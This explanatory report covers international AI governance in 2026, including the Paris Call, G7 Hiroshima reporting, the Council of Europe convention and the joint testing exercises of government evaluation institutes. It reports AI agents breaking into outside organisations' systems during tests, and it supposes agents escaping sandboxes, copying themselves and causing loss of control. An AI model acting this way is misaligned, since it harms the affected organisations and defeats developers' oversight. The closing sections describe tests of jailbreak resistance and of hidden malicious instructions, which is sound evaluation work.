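The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there, each country applies them through its own law, and the members review one another's progress. The board can't fine anyone, but it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. An AI version could list the models or developers that need the closest attention and leave testing and enforcement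 to national authorities, which would avoid a long treaty negotiation.

Carney lacks the American support that the financial board had. The United States belonged to that board from the start, had just been through the financial crisis, and already had regulators with power over its banks. In 2026 the Trump administration rejects global oversight of AI, and no American regulator has similar power over frontier developers. An AI board without the United States could still agree on how to test a model or classify an incident, but its members wouldn't supervise most of the companies on its list.

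After Carney raised the idea, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met his foreign counterparts and spoke of working with partners on "regulation on AI safety and reliability". When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he suggested it was not. Canada also has less AI regulation of its own than the EU, since its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

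Carney returned to the subject in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before. He reportedly proposed methods for monitoring AI and ways to share lessons from incidents. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Canada's summary of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable. Talking to Xi makes sense for a leader seeking global rules, since China has most of the leading developers outside the United States, but it may also make American officials more suspicious of that effort.

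### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part, many by video. Companies as well as governments signed this declaration, which contains three sets of commitments.

**Shared evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would help signatories such as Sierra Leone, which can't run tests like those of the British institute. But the text doesn't specify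 who decides what is sensitive, so a developer could withhold an embarrassing result on security grounds, which would sometimes be valid.

Developers *commit* to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms that can shut down a model "within their control, including during training and internal use". They only *recognise the importance* of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect internal researchers, and only *acknowledge* the danger of stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model.

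The shutdown promise is the most useful part of the declaration for the incidents of 2026, because it applies before release, where the AI Act is weakest. If an agent in a test starts attacking an outside company, the developer should be able to cut off the agent's servers within moments. The promise doesn't help with software the agent has already copied to someone else's machines, because the developer can't control it there. The declaration sets no time limit for a shutdown and doesn't require anyone to check that the mechanism works.

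Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment means more in France, where authorities can point to the AI Act and its Code of Practice, than in the United States, which has no binding federal standard. Governments recognise that laws need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including when it crosses a border, though this recognition is only a first step. Such laws could matter a lot to a Dutch company seeking compensation from a Californian developer.

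The third commitment, on early warning, covers rapid alerts and a shared classification of incidents. It includes "precursor signals", which could cover near misses such as an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox but is caught before it does any damage. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories do not commit to creating a permanent body, only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

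The Paris text covers more topics than the Call for Control, adding liability, whistleblowers and internal use, but its requirements are weaker. It replaces "mandatory" testing with support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it omits capability thresholds and the international institution. Much of this is probably because companies signed the Paris text, so its wording had to be acceptable to OpenAI, a constraint that a leader signing alone doesn't face.

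### Two versions, and the missing names

The governments published slightly different texts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version on Government.nl compare as follows:

| | Canadian version, 9 November | Dutch version, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
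| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| Where results are urgent | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, plus verification |

The word "verification" also appears in the French presidency's English text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada published its version about an hour before the French one, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference is less important than it looks, because the word appears in a sentence about what the participants agree is urgent, and none of the commitments that follow creates a verification system.

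The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains why the list of governments has grown. It is harder to explain why Sakana AI, a company based in Tokyo, is missing from the Dutch list, where Japan first appears. Because the lists differ, it helps to name the version used when citing the number of signatories.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are on neither list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the declaration covers some leading American developers but leaves out some of their competitors. A signatory that holds back a risky model could lose customers to Google.

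The two declarations also have few governments in common. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control are on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany is missing, as is the European Commission, which would have to enforce much of what the text describes. Germany has no obvious objection to the content, so its absence may have more to do with how quickly France put the text together than with policy.

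CeSIA, a French organisation that works on AI safety, criticised the declaration for being unenforceable, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is accurate, because a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and without an agreed limit it would be hard to prove that the promise had been broken. Macron was more positive, writing that he had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, incident alerts and responsibility, though "all" can't include Bessent's government.

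The better reply to CeSIA is that existing laws could provide enforcement. If a developer publicly promises a shutdown mechanism and doesn't build one, European officials can ask about it when they examine the company under the AI Act, and a court might consider the promise when deciding whether the company was negligent. This works only where such laws exist, which in practice mostly means the EU.

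### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the two declarations, it creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. They must assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life, give people a way to complain about serious violations, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

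Its scope has several large gaps:

- **Private companies.** The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose whether to apply the convention's rules or use other measures.
- **National security.** States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside it completely.
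- **Research and development.** Systems that are not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention applies when the Dutch welfare office uses a model to look for fraud, but the state can leave it aside when the Dutch intelligence service uses the same model to sort intercepted messages. The convention adds almost nothing if OpenAI trains a stronger model in California, even if the United States ratifies it. The exception for testing might cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's records during an experiment, but legislators would first have to turn that into a rule for developers.

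The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from the Council's own members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, and the same would be true of Canada's or Japan's. Because the EU joined as a bloc, the three have to come mainly from Council members outside it, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The United States signed under Biden, but ratification needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and Trump has shown no interest in asking for it.

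The convention may be most useful for frontier AI as a basis for further agreements. It is open to countries outside Europe and sets up a regular conference of its parties, who could negotiate an additional agreement on incident reports or testing more quickly than the 193 UN members could. None of the governments behind the two declarations has made such an agreement a priority.

### What leverage these countries have

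The main objection to shared controls is that they can't reach the leading developers without the United States. Most of those developers are American, and their government opposes international rules and could protect them from foreign ones. Canada, France, the Nordic countries and others can still put some pressure on developers, but how well that works depends on what they want a developer to do.

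Market access is the strongest source of leverage. The EU's AI Act already attaches conditions to sales by foreign companies. A developer might leave Norway, with fewer than six million people, to avoid a rule it disliked, but it would be much less willing to leave the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together, which have about 700 million people, roughly twice the US population. If these countries asked for the same test report in the same format, complying would also cost less than meeting five sets of rules.

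But they have made no such promise to each other, and carrying out the threat would hurt them too. A bank that lost access to the best model would lose a tool for finding flaws in its software, while criminals would keep using whatever models they could get. Trump could also retaliate. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. And conditions on sales don't stop a company from training a model in America or using it internally.

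Procurement avoids some of these problems, because a government needs no new law to decide what it buys. A health ministry's contract could require an independent safety evaluation and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. If the supplier broke those terms, the ministry could sue or stop paying, and the Paris Call offers no such remedies. But one Nordic ministry is a small customer for OpenAI and has little leverage on its own, so the signatories would need to use a common clause in all their contracts. Each contract would also normally cover only the product being bought.

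**Chip-making equipment** looks like the strongest source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies supply other essential machines and chemicals. The Dutch, German and Japanese governments each signed at least one of the two declarations. If they restricted these exports, they could in principle slow the supply of chips to every frontier developer.

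The Netherlands is very unlikely to restrict sales of ASML's machines to put pressure on American AI companies. The machines go to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, so a restriction would hit phones, cars and Europe's own AI companies as well as OpenAI. Factories that already have the machines could keep using them for some time, although they need parts and maintenance. ASML also relies on components from the United States, which could block their supply in return. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but under American pressure. It would need an emergency to use the same power against American companies, because it is a small country that depends on the United States for its defence.

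Expertise is a less dramatic source of influence but probably a more useful one. Bengio's group LawZero is in Montreal, and Britain has the strongest government testing team outside the United States. People who can design reliable tests can influence what counts as safe, especially when developers are asking for common standards. The September White House accord requires an outside auditor to check each company's controls. If the Paris signatories produced a good public method first, American auditors might adopt it to save work, regardless of Kratsios's views on global governance. But companies can ignore expert advice, and evaluators depend on them for access to models.

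The objection is too broad, because countries without leading developers can set conditions for the sale of a model, get incident reports from companies that sell to them, and influence how models are tested. With political will, they could do most of this in a year or two. They have much less influence over how securely an American company runs its experiments or how quickly it uses one model to build the next. The summer's incidents came from that part of development, where the signatories still depend on the companies' cooperation or a change in US policy.

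## What the G7 has agreed, and what came of it

Several governments behind the Paris Call also meet the United States in the Group of Seven (G7), where they can try to change American policy directly. The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent staff or power to make law. Its leaders meet once a year, its ministers and officials more often, and a joint statement needs every member's consent.

Any member can therefore block a text, and on AI the United States is the most likely to do so. But when the G7 agrees on a text about frontier models, the United States has accepted the wording, which it never did for the Paris Call.

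The presidency passes to another country each January. The country that holds it hosts the meetings and chooses the priorities, so the group's approach to AI has changed from year to year:

| Year | Presidency | Main work on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Japan | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct |
| 2024 | Italy | Design and trial of a reporting framework |
| 2025 | Canada | Launch of the framework; help for small businesses that want to use AI |
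| 2026 | France | Revised framework; talks on frontier models |
| 2027 | United States | Not yet known |

The Hiroshima Process has outlasted three presidencies, probably in part because the OECD, which does have permanent staff, took over running its reporting framework.

### The principles and code of 2023

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists its four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and joint projects. The code appeared on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It asks developers to:

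1. identify, assess and reduce risks before and during deployment, using internal and independent external tests
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment
3. publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses suit them
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
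6. protect their systems, including the weights, against hackers and disloyal staff
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks
8. invest in safety research
9. give priority to problems such as climate change and disease
10. support international technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The risks under the first action include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Governments had much the same worries in 2026. The fourth action is also fairly specific, asking developers to share evaluation reports and information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities" (quoted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, 2024). Under the code, a company that discovered in testing that its model could escape a sandbox would tell its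 competitors and the relevant governments.

Under the code, developers should also not deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety or security, but "substantial" is not defined. At first the G7 had no way of finding out whether developers followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers meeting in Trento promised to monitor it and asked the OECD to work out how, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

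### Who reports, and who doesn't

A company answers questions about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. Companies have to report at least once a year. The closest the framework comes to a penalty is that the OECD can remove a company from its public list of participants for missing a year or for acting in a way that contradicts its report.

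The OECD published the first round of reports, from 19 organisations, in April 2025, and later submissions brought the total to 25. It launched a revised version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 and published 31 reports under it on 2 October. Reports from four small organisations followed in November.

The increase from 19 to 31 is weak evidence about frontier AI. On the OECD's list of reports, 16 of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again, and 15 were new. Nine of the new organisations are French, in the year of France's presidency, while the first round had no French participants. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice. These organisations may use AI very responsibly, but a government can't learn much from their reports about the models that worry it.

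| Developer | First round | Revised version, by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported (one American entry has no name) |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported in October 2025 | No report, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | No report | No report, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No report | No report |
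| xAI | No report | No report |

More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had promised to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). About 20 had done so by the end of November. Meta and Mistral had helped design the original questionnaire as members of a 17-organisation task force. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can't take part, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles.

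### What the reports contain

The first version had 39 questions on seven subjects, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content. From the answers, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing.

An independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was more critical. It covered the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and drew on a survey of 110 people who work on AI and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models and ten did some of both, so readers often could not compare two companies' answers to the same question. Most answers were high-level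 and hard to verify. Few companies gave figures, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?". A developer could truthfully answer that it tests models for dangerous abilities before release without saying how long the tests took, what they found or whether a bad result had ever delayed a launch. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and pointed readers to documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to write detailed answers.

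Companies are divided about how comparable the reports should be. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Many had struggled to tell how much detail the OECD wanted. But when the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. Taking part is voluntary, and the researchers accepted that simple rankings could put companies off. Yet comparing companies' safety measures was one of the reasons for creating the framework.

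Version 2.0 addresses some of these complaints. According to the Japanese communications ministry's guide for participants, it has different questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them, covers AI agents, and mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers. That should make the answers easier to compare. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report on AI risk, points out that a company can still describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or the measure that addresses it. For example, a developer could describe its safety committee at length without mentioning biological weapons. The OECD plans to analyse the new reports, including all those it received by 1 September 2026.

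### From Kananaskis to Paris

By the time the G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, Trump had returned to office and Vance had warned the Paris summit against regulation. The leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity". Its main follow-up came in December, when ministers agreed a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, according to the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025). The plan was useful and no member had a reason to oppose it, but it had little to do with controlling frontier models.

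G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and made security the first of their four priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that criminals and hostile states might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They praised the revised reporting framework and promised talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They also wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these dangers. The declaration doesn't mention loss of control or use the word "frontier", although the Hiroshima code had raised the possibility of self-copying models two and a half years earlier.

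### The coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at Evian

France hosted the leaders at Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Trump administration had just barred all foreigners, including citizens of G7 allies, from Anthropic's two most advanced models, which made for an awkward start to a discussion of shared AI policy. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) quoted Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE as saying that countries cut off in this way could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position".

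The heads of about a dozen technology companies joined the leaders for a closed-door lunch on the last day. At the lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Amodei suggested that the members cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips and their components that would exclude China, and on responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

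Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a narrower plan for a formal international forum that would set accepted testing standards and give governments impartial analysis of what models can do. The forum could in principle include China, which Amodei's chip policy would make the coalition's opponent.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. He compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Ground News' *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*. The lunch is therefore a likely starting point for the "technology stability" board he was promoting by September. But Carney had told reporters on his way to Evian that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", so he seems to have wanted both American leadership and some protection against it. Trump also took part in the discussion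 of a US-led effort to coordinate standards, alongside his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

The leaders did not create a coalition. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also called on financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks (MLex, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Separately, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models.

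Finance was a sensible place to begin because the G7's finance ministries and central banks have worked together for decades, and even a government that dislikes AI regulation wants its banks to survive a cyberattack. The statement gave those officials a subject to study, but it placed no new duty on the companies whose heads had attended the lunch.

### The October statement and the high-level group

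OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing incidents became public over the summer, and governments began to talk about new institutions. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. Their French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarised from the Japanese government's translation. This time the text used the term "frontier AI models" and listed unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control among the risks. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and saw a need to coordinate the sharing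 of information about risks and incidents.

A chair's statement is weaker than the May declaration, because the chair can summarise a discussion without every government agreeing to each sentence. Still, American officials took part, and the change in five months is noticeable. The incidents had probably made it harder for any government to discuss AI security without mentioning control.

Solomon's organisation did not appear in the statement. The ministers preferred to use existing bodies, such as the network of government testing institutes, the international standards organisations, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. A dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's own work on frontier AI was one of several options they considered, but they did not decide to set it up.

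The group would connect four channels that already deal with some part of the problem:

| Existing channel | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors |
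| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries |

Suppose a new model finds a flaw in software that banks use for international payments, and a hostile state starts exploiting it. Cybersecurity agencies would have to get the software fixed, central banks would decide whether to interrupt payments, and diplomats would deal with the hostile state. Digital ministries would probably know the model's developer best. Each of the four has its own G7 group, but nobody is responsible for bringing them together quickly. A senior official with the authority to do that could save time, even without any power over the developer.

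Such a group would also cost very little. The main obstacle may be that the United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and will decide how much time the G7 spends on frontier AI. A coordinating group of seven allies is much more limited than the global governance structures that Kratsios rejected at the UN, so Washington could accept it without contradicting him if it wanted to.

### A coalition of democracies or a universal body

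The Call for Control asks UN members to explore creating an international institution, while Amodei and Hassabis proposed a smaller group under American leadership. People who favour a coalition usually argue first that it would be faster. The G7 published the Hiroshima code less than six months after launching the process, whereas the UN, with 193 members, did not hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance until July 2026. But a universal body isn't always slow. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its founding treaty took effect in July 1957, during the Cold War, with the support of both superpowers. A small group like the G7 can also get stuck, because it can't move faster than its most reluctant member.

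Trust is a better argument for the coalition. A government that learns of an unpatched flaw in its power grid will tell its allies before it tells 192 other countries, some of which would use the information to attack. G7 members already share a good deal of intelligence. However, Li (2026) writes in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the problem for the allies is that the companies ask for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shape them. The United States had just cut its allies off from two models, so a coalition it led would need some guarantee against a repeat, and the reports of the lunch mention none.

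Countries outside the group have even less reason to trust it. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the October meeting, but only for the part about protecting young people online. The discussion of frontier AI was limited to the G7 and the OECD. If such a coalition later wrote testing standards and asked Kenya to adopt them, the Kenyan government could fairly object that it had attended the meeting but been excluded from the discussion of frontier AI.

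Whether China has to take part depends on what the countries are trying to do. They don't need China to repair their own software or warn each other about incidents. They can even test many Chinese models without its help, since Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading ones. But a limit on dangerous capabilities or on the pace of development would need China, because Chinese developers would otherwise catch up. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that a universal agreement of this kind was becoming harder to reach, and China has been promoting its own global AI cooperation organisation since July 2025.

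The two approaches can be combined. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It started small, wrote standards and gradually admitted other countries, including China in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of dealing with countries on its blacklist. An AI coalition could start with incident reports and testing methods and expand in the same way. Amodei's plan to exclude China from the chip trade would make that difficult, because China is unlikely to join a body whose members are trying to hold back its industry. Governments that want to keep a universal agreement possible would do better to handle chip controls outside the coalition.

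### Shared wording, shared procedure and changed conduct

The G7 has been most successful at agreeing on language. By August 2026, Japan's communications ministry counted 69 countries and the EU in the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which supports the process. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the G7 members' AI rules, found them highly compatible, and suggested that the Hiroshima code could link them. They finished it in October 2024, three months before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The differences between members' rules have since grown despite the code.

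Common language has some practical value. Japanese and Canadian officials can discuss a model's risks without first arguing over definitions, and a company can use one safety document in several countries. But the agreement can be shallow. In the 2023 Hiroshima code, the G7 asked developers to share information about incidents, and three years later its ministers were still discussing the need for a common approach to sharing it.

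The evidence of shared procedure is modest. Since 2025, companies in several countries have answered the same questions once a year, and anyone can read the results. The procedure is weakest where governments would most need it. Nobody checks the answers, two leading American developers have never taken part, and the G7 has no joint system for reporting incidents.

There is very little evidence that the G7 has changed what developers do. The best comes from the interviews by Ema and colleagues, in which many participants said that preparing a report had made departments talk to each other and think about who was responsible for what. This is plausible, and it could lead to better decisions. But most of the people interviewed had written their company's report, so they had some reason to think it worthwhile. None of the findings shows that a company ran an additional test, delayed a model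 or fixed a weakness because of the framework.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, even though both companies had reported since the first round and the questionnaire covers security and the handling of incidents. This is some evidence against the value of reporting, but it doesn't prove that reporting is useless. Nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without it, and companies that don't report may have kept incidents quiet.

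Comparing the companies that report with those that don't would not settle the matter either, because a developer that already takes safety seriously finds the questionnaire easy to fill in and has more to gain from publishing its answers. If Anthropic turned out to be more careful than xAI, that would not show that the G7 was the cause. Researchers would need to follow the same companies over several years and look for changes that a report had prompted, such as a new test that a developer added after reading about a competitor's. The yearly reports could eventually make such a study possible if companies start to describe what they actually did.

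## How government testing bodies work together

In October 2026, the G7's digital ministers decided to rely on existing bodies, including the international network of government testing institutes. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their governments disagree about whether to regulate frontier models at all, but their technical staff have kept meeting.

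Government testing bodies can work together despite differences in national law because they all need test results that are comparable. If testers in Brussels and Washington get different scores for the same model, both need to know whether the model or the test changed.

This kind of cooperation requires little of a government that dislikes international rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member, hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says in its statement *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to spread practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

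### How "safety" left the name

The US commerce and state departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States became the network's first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the members chose AI-generated content, model testing, and risk assessment as their three subjects.

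Britain then dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025. In June the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards. In December the whole group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The Trump administration's dislike of the term "AI safety" is a more likely reason, since a neutral name made it easier for the Americans to stay.

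CAISI's name may have changed again. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) called one of its partners the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". This is probably CAISI under a new name following Trump's September order on terminology.

The Network's work has changed along with its name. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI, and it covers tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. Those tests matter most for the risks that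 governments cite. But the guidance doesn't prove that the members have lost interest in safety, because automated tests are the easiest to standardise and the members plan to turn to agents next.

### The three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. They were mainly meant to compare methods, so they are more useful for learning about testing than about the models.

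| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, two for each set of tasks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Agents handling fraud and private data, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
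| Other members | Gave input | All took part | All except the US took part |

### Three scores for one model

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama model the same public tests. On the mathematics test, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and 96.4% in the American one. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and used different software to extract its final answers. After they corrected this, the score in Singapore's run rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

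The reading test is more instructive because no team had made a mistake. The model reads a passage and answers a question about it, or says that the passage doesn't contain the answer. For questions that have an answer, the score depends on precision, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

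If the correct answer is "Normandy" and the model writes "Normandy, northern France", its recall is 1 but its precision is only 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5. An instruction to use as few words as possible could double the score without improving the model's knowledge.

Each team had written its own instructions:

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
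| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, adjusted to this test | 82.7 |

The British and American teams reported margins of error below half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. The British score shows roughly what the model does with a plain request, while the American score is closer to what it can do when someone works on improving the instructions. If a law set a limit at 80, the model would exceed it on the American test but not on the British one. For a dangerous ability, the American method is safer because an attacker would also spend time improving the instructions.

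The Network's 2026 guidance settles part of this. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them adapt the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. It also recommends that they record what they changed. Two teams that follow this advice could still put in different amounts of effort, and so get different scores.

### Safeguards in ten languages

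The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them all on two models, and native speakers judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the native speakers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and those against deliberate attempts to get round the rules were the weakest.

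A third model also graded the answers and disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

National law also affected the scoring. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about violating copyright concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a user copy it there isn't a violation. It still is a violation in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. Testers in countries with different laws can share a method, but they have to agree which country's rules define a bad answer.

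The British team ran separate hacking tests on Mistral Large, using more than 130,000 prompts. France supplied one of the two test sets, Japan and South Korea translated material, and the United States helped with the analysis.

### Agents, and an exercise without the Americans

By July 2025 the institutes were testing agents. In the part led by Singapore, a safe agent had to refuse a fraudulent request, ignore malicious instructions hidden in a file, or ask before sending private data to the wrong person. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the average pass rate across languages was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates were lower than those for conversation in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

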